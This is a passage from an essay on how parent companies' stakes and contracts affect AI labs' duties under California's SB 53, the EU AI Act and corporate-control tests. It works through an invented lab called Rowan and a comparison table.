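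The three-year limit has a similar drawback. It stops a parent from locking a lab into poor terms for a decade, but the lab cannot secure good terms for that long either, and each renewal is another chance for hold-up.

### Whose revenue and whose model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Every frontier developer must publish certain information when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

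A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. A lab with $80 million in revenue counts as large if a parent with $200 billion in revenue controls it. The law adds the parent's whole revenue, not just a share proportional to its stake. If the parent doesn't control the lab, the lab is well under the limit.

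A small lab's duty to publish a safety policy can depend on what "control" means, which SB 53 doesn't define. The act's wording on affiliates closely resembles American securities rules, which, as Laster noted, set no minimum shareholding and include control "by contract, or otherwise". If a Californian court borrowed that definition, as it might, a computing contract would at least be relevant. The court could equally look for control of the board.

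The EU AI Act assigns most duties for general-purpose models to the provider, regardless of a parent's shareholding. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers must document their models and give other companies the information they need to build on them, which slightly limits a parent's leverage over a lab that builds on its model. For the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

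A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If a parent trained its model with 6 × 10^25 operations, a lab that adapted it for hospitals would become a provider if it used 3 × 10^25 operations, but not if it used 10^24. Its documentation duties would then cover only its changes. If the lab doesn't know how much computing the parent used and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model in the most powerful category is a third of 10^25 operations.

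These rules apply to the model itself. A lab that sells a medical product built on the model may have separate duties for that product, even if the parent remains the model's provider.

### One lab under every test

Rowan is an invented Delaware lab that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its parent owns 20 percent of the votes, appoints two of the seven directors and is Rowan's only computing supplier. The parent also has an exclusive licence to sell the model and sells it under Rowan's name. Rowan's yearly revenue is $80 million, and the parent's is far above $500 million. For the Hong Kong test, suppose Rowan's shares are listed there. The last column shows what would change if the parent gave up its shares and board seats but kept the supply and licence contracts.

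| Test | 20 percent stake and contracts | Contracts only |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's 2025 definition | No control | No control |
| Older Delaware cases, if they still apply | Control possible over a decision the parent forced on Rowan | Control very unlikely, after *KKR Financial* |
| Consolidation | Only if the parent directs Rowan's main activities | The same |
| Significant influence | Presumed | No shares to account for |
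| British merger control | Material influence likely | Material influence possible |
| Hong Kong connected transactions | Yes | Normally no |
| SB 53 affiliate | Unclear | Unclear, but less likely |
| Provider under the EU AI Act | Rowan | Rowan |

Selling the shares would free the parent from Hong Kong's votes and caps, and probably from any duty to Rowan's other shareholders, but Rowan would still need the parent's computing just as much. A parent that wanted power over a lab with as few legal duties as possible might therefore prefer a contract to a large stake, though it would give up its share of the lab's success.

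Under SB 53, the duty to publish a safety policy can fall only on Rowan, because Rowan trained the model and the parent only supplied the machines. Whether Rowan has that duty depends on whether the parent is an affiliate. If Rowan must publish a policy, it may struggle to keep the promises it makes there. For example, Rowan could commit to watching for misuse, but the parent deals with the customers and runs the servers, so Rowan would need a contract that gave it the records.

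Incident reporting raises a similar problem. SB 53 gives Rowan 15 days to report a critical incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the parent's staff noticed an incident first and took three weeks to tell Rowan, the state could hear about it more than a month after it happened, and it isn't clear that either company would have broken the law. In California, the theft of a model is a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives a provider five days to report a theft, so Rowan would need prompt notice from the parent under the code too.

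Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires the parent to stop a release just because it owns the computers. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but officials have no power to order it to withhold a model. In the EU, the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. That order would go to Rowan, which might not be able to carry it out alone, because the parent has the exclusive right to sell the model and runs the computers.

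Rowan should therefore ask for a right to suspend the licence for safety reasons without owing damages. The parent would probably want the same right, and could misuse it to delay a model that competed with its own. That would be harder if the contract required written reasons and limited each suspension to perhaps 30 days unless an independent expert agreed to more.
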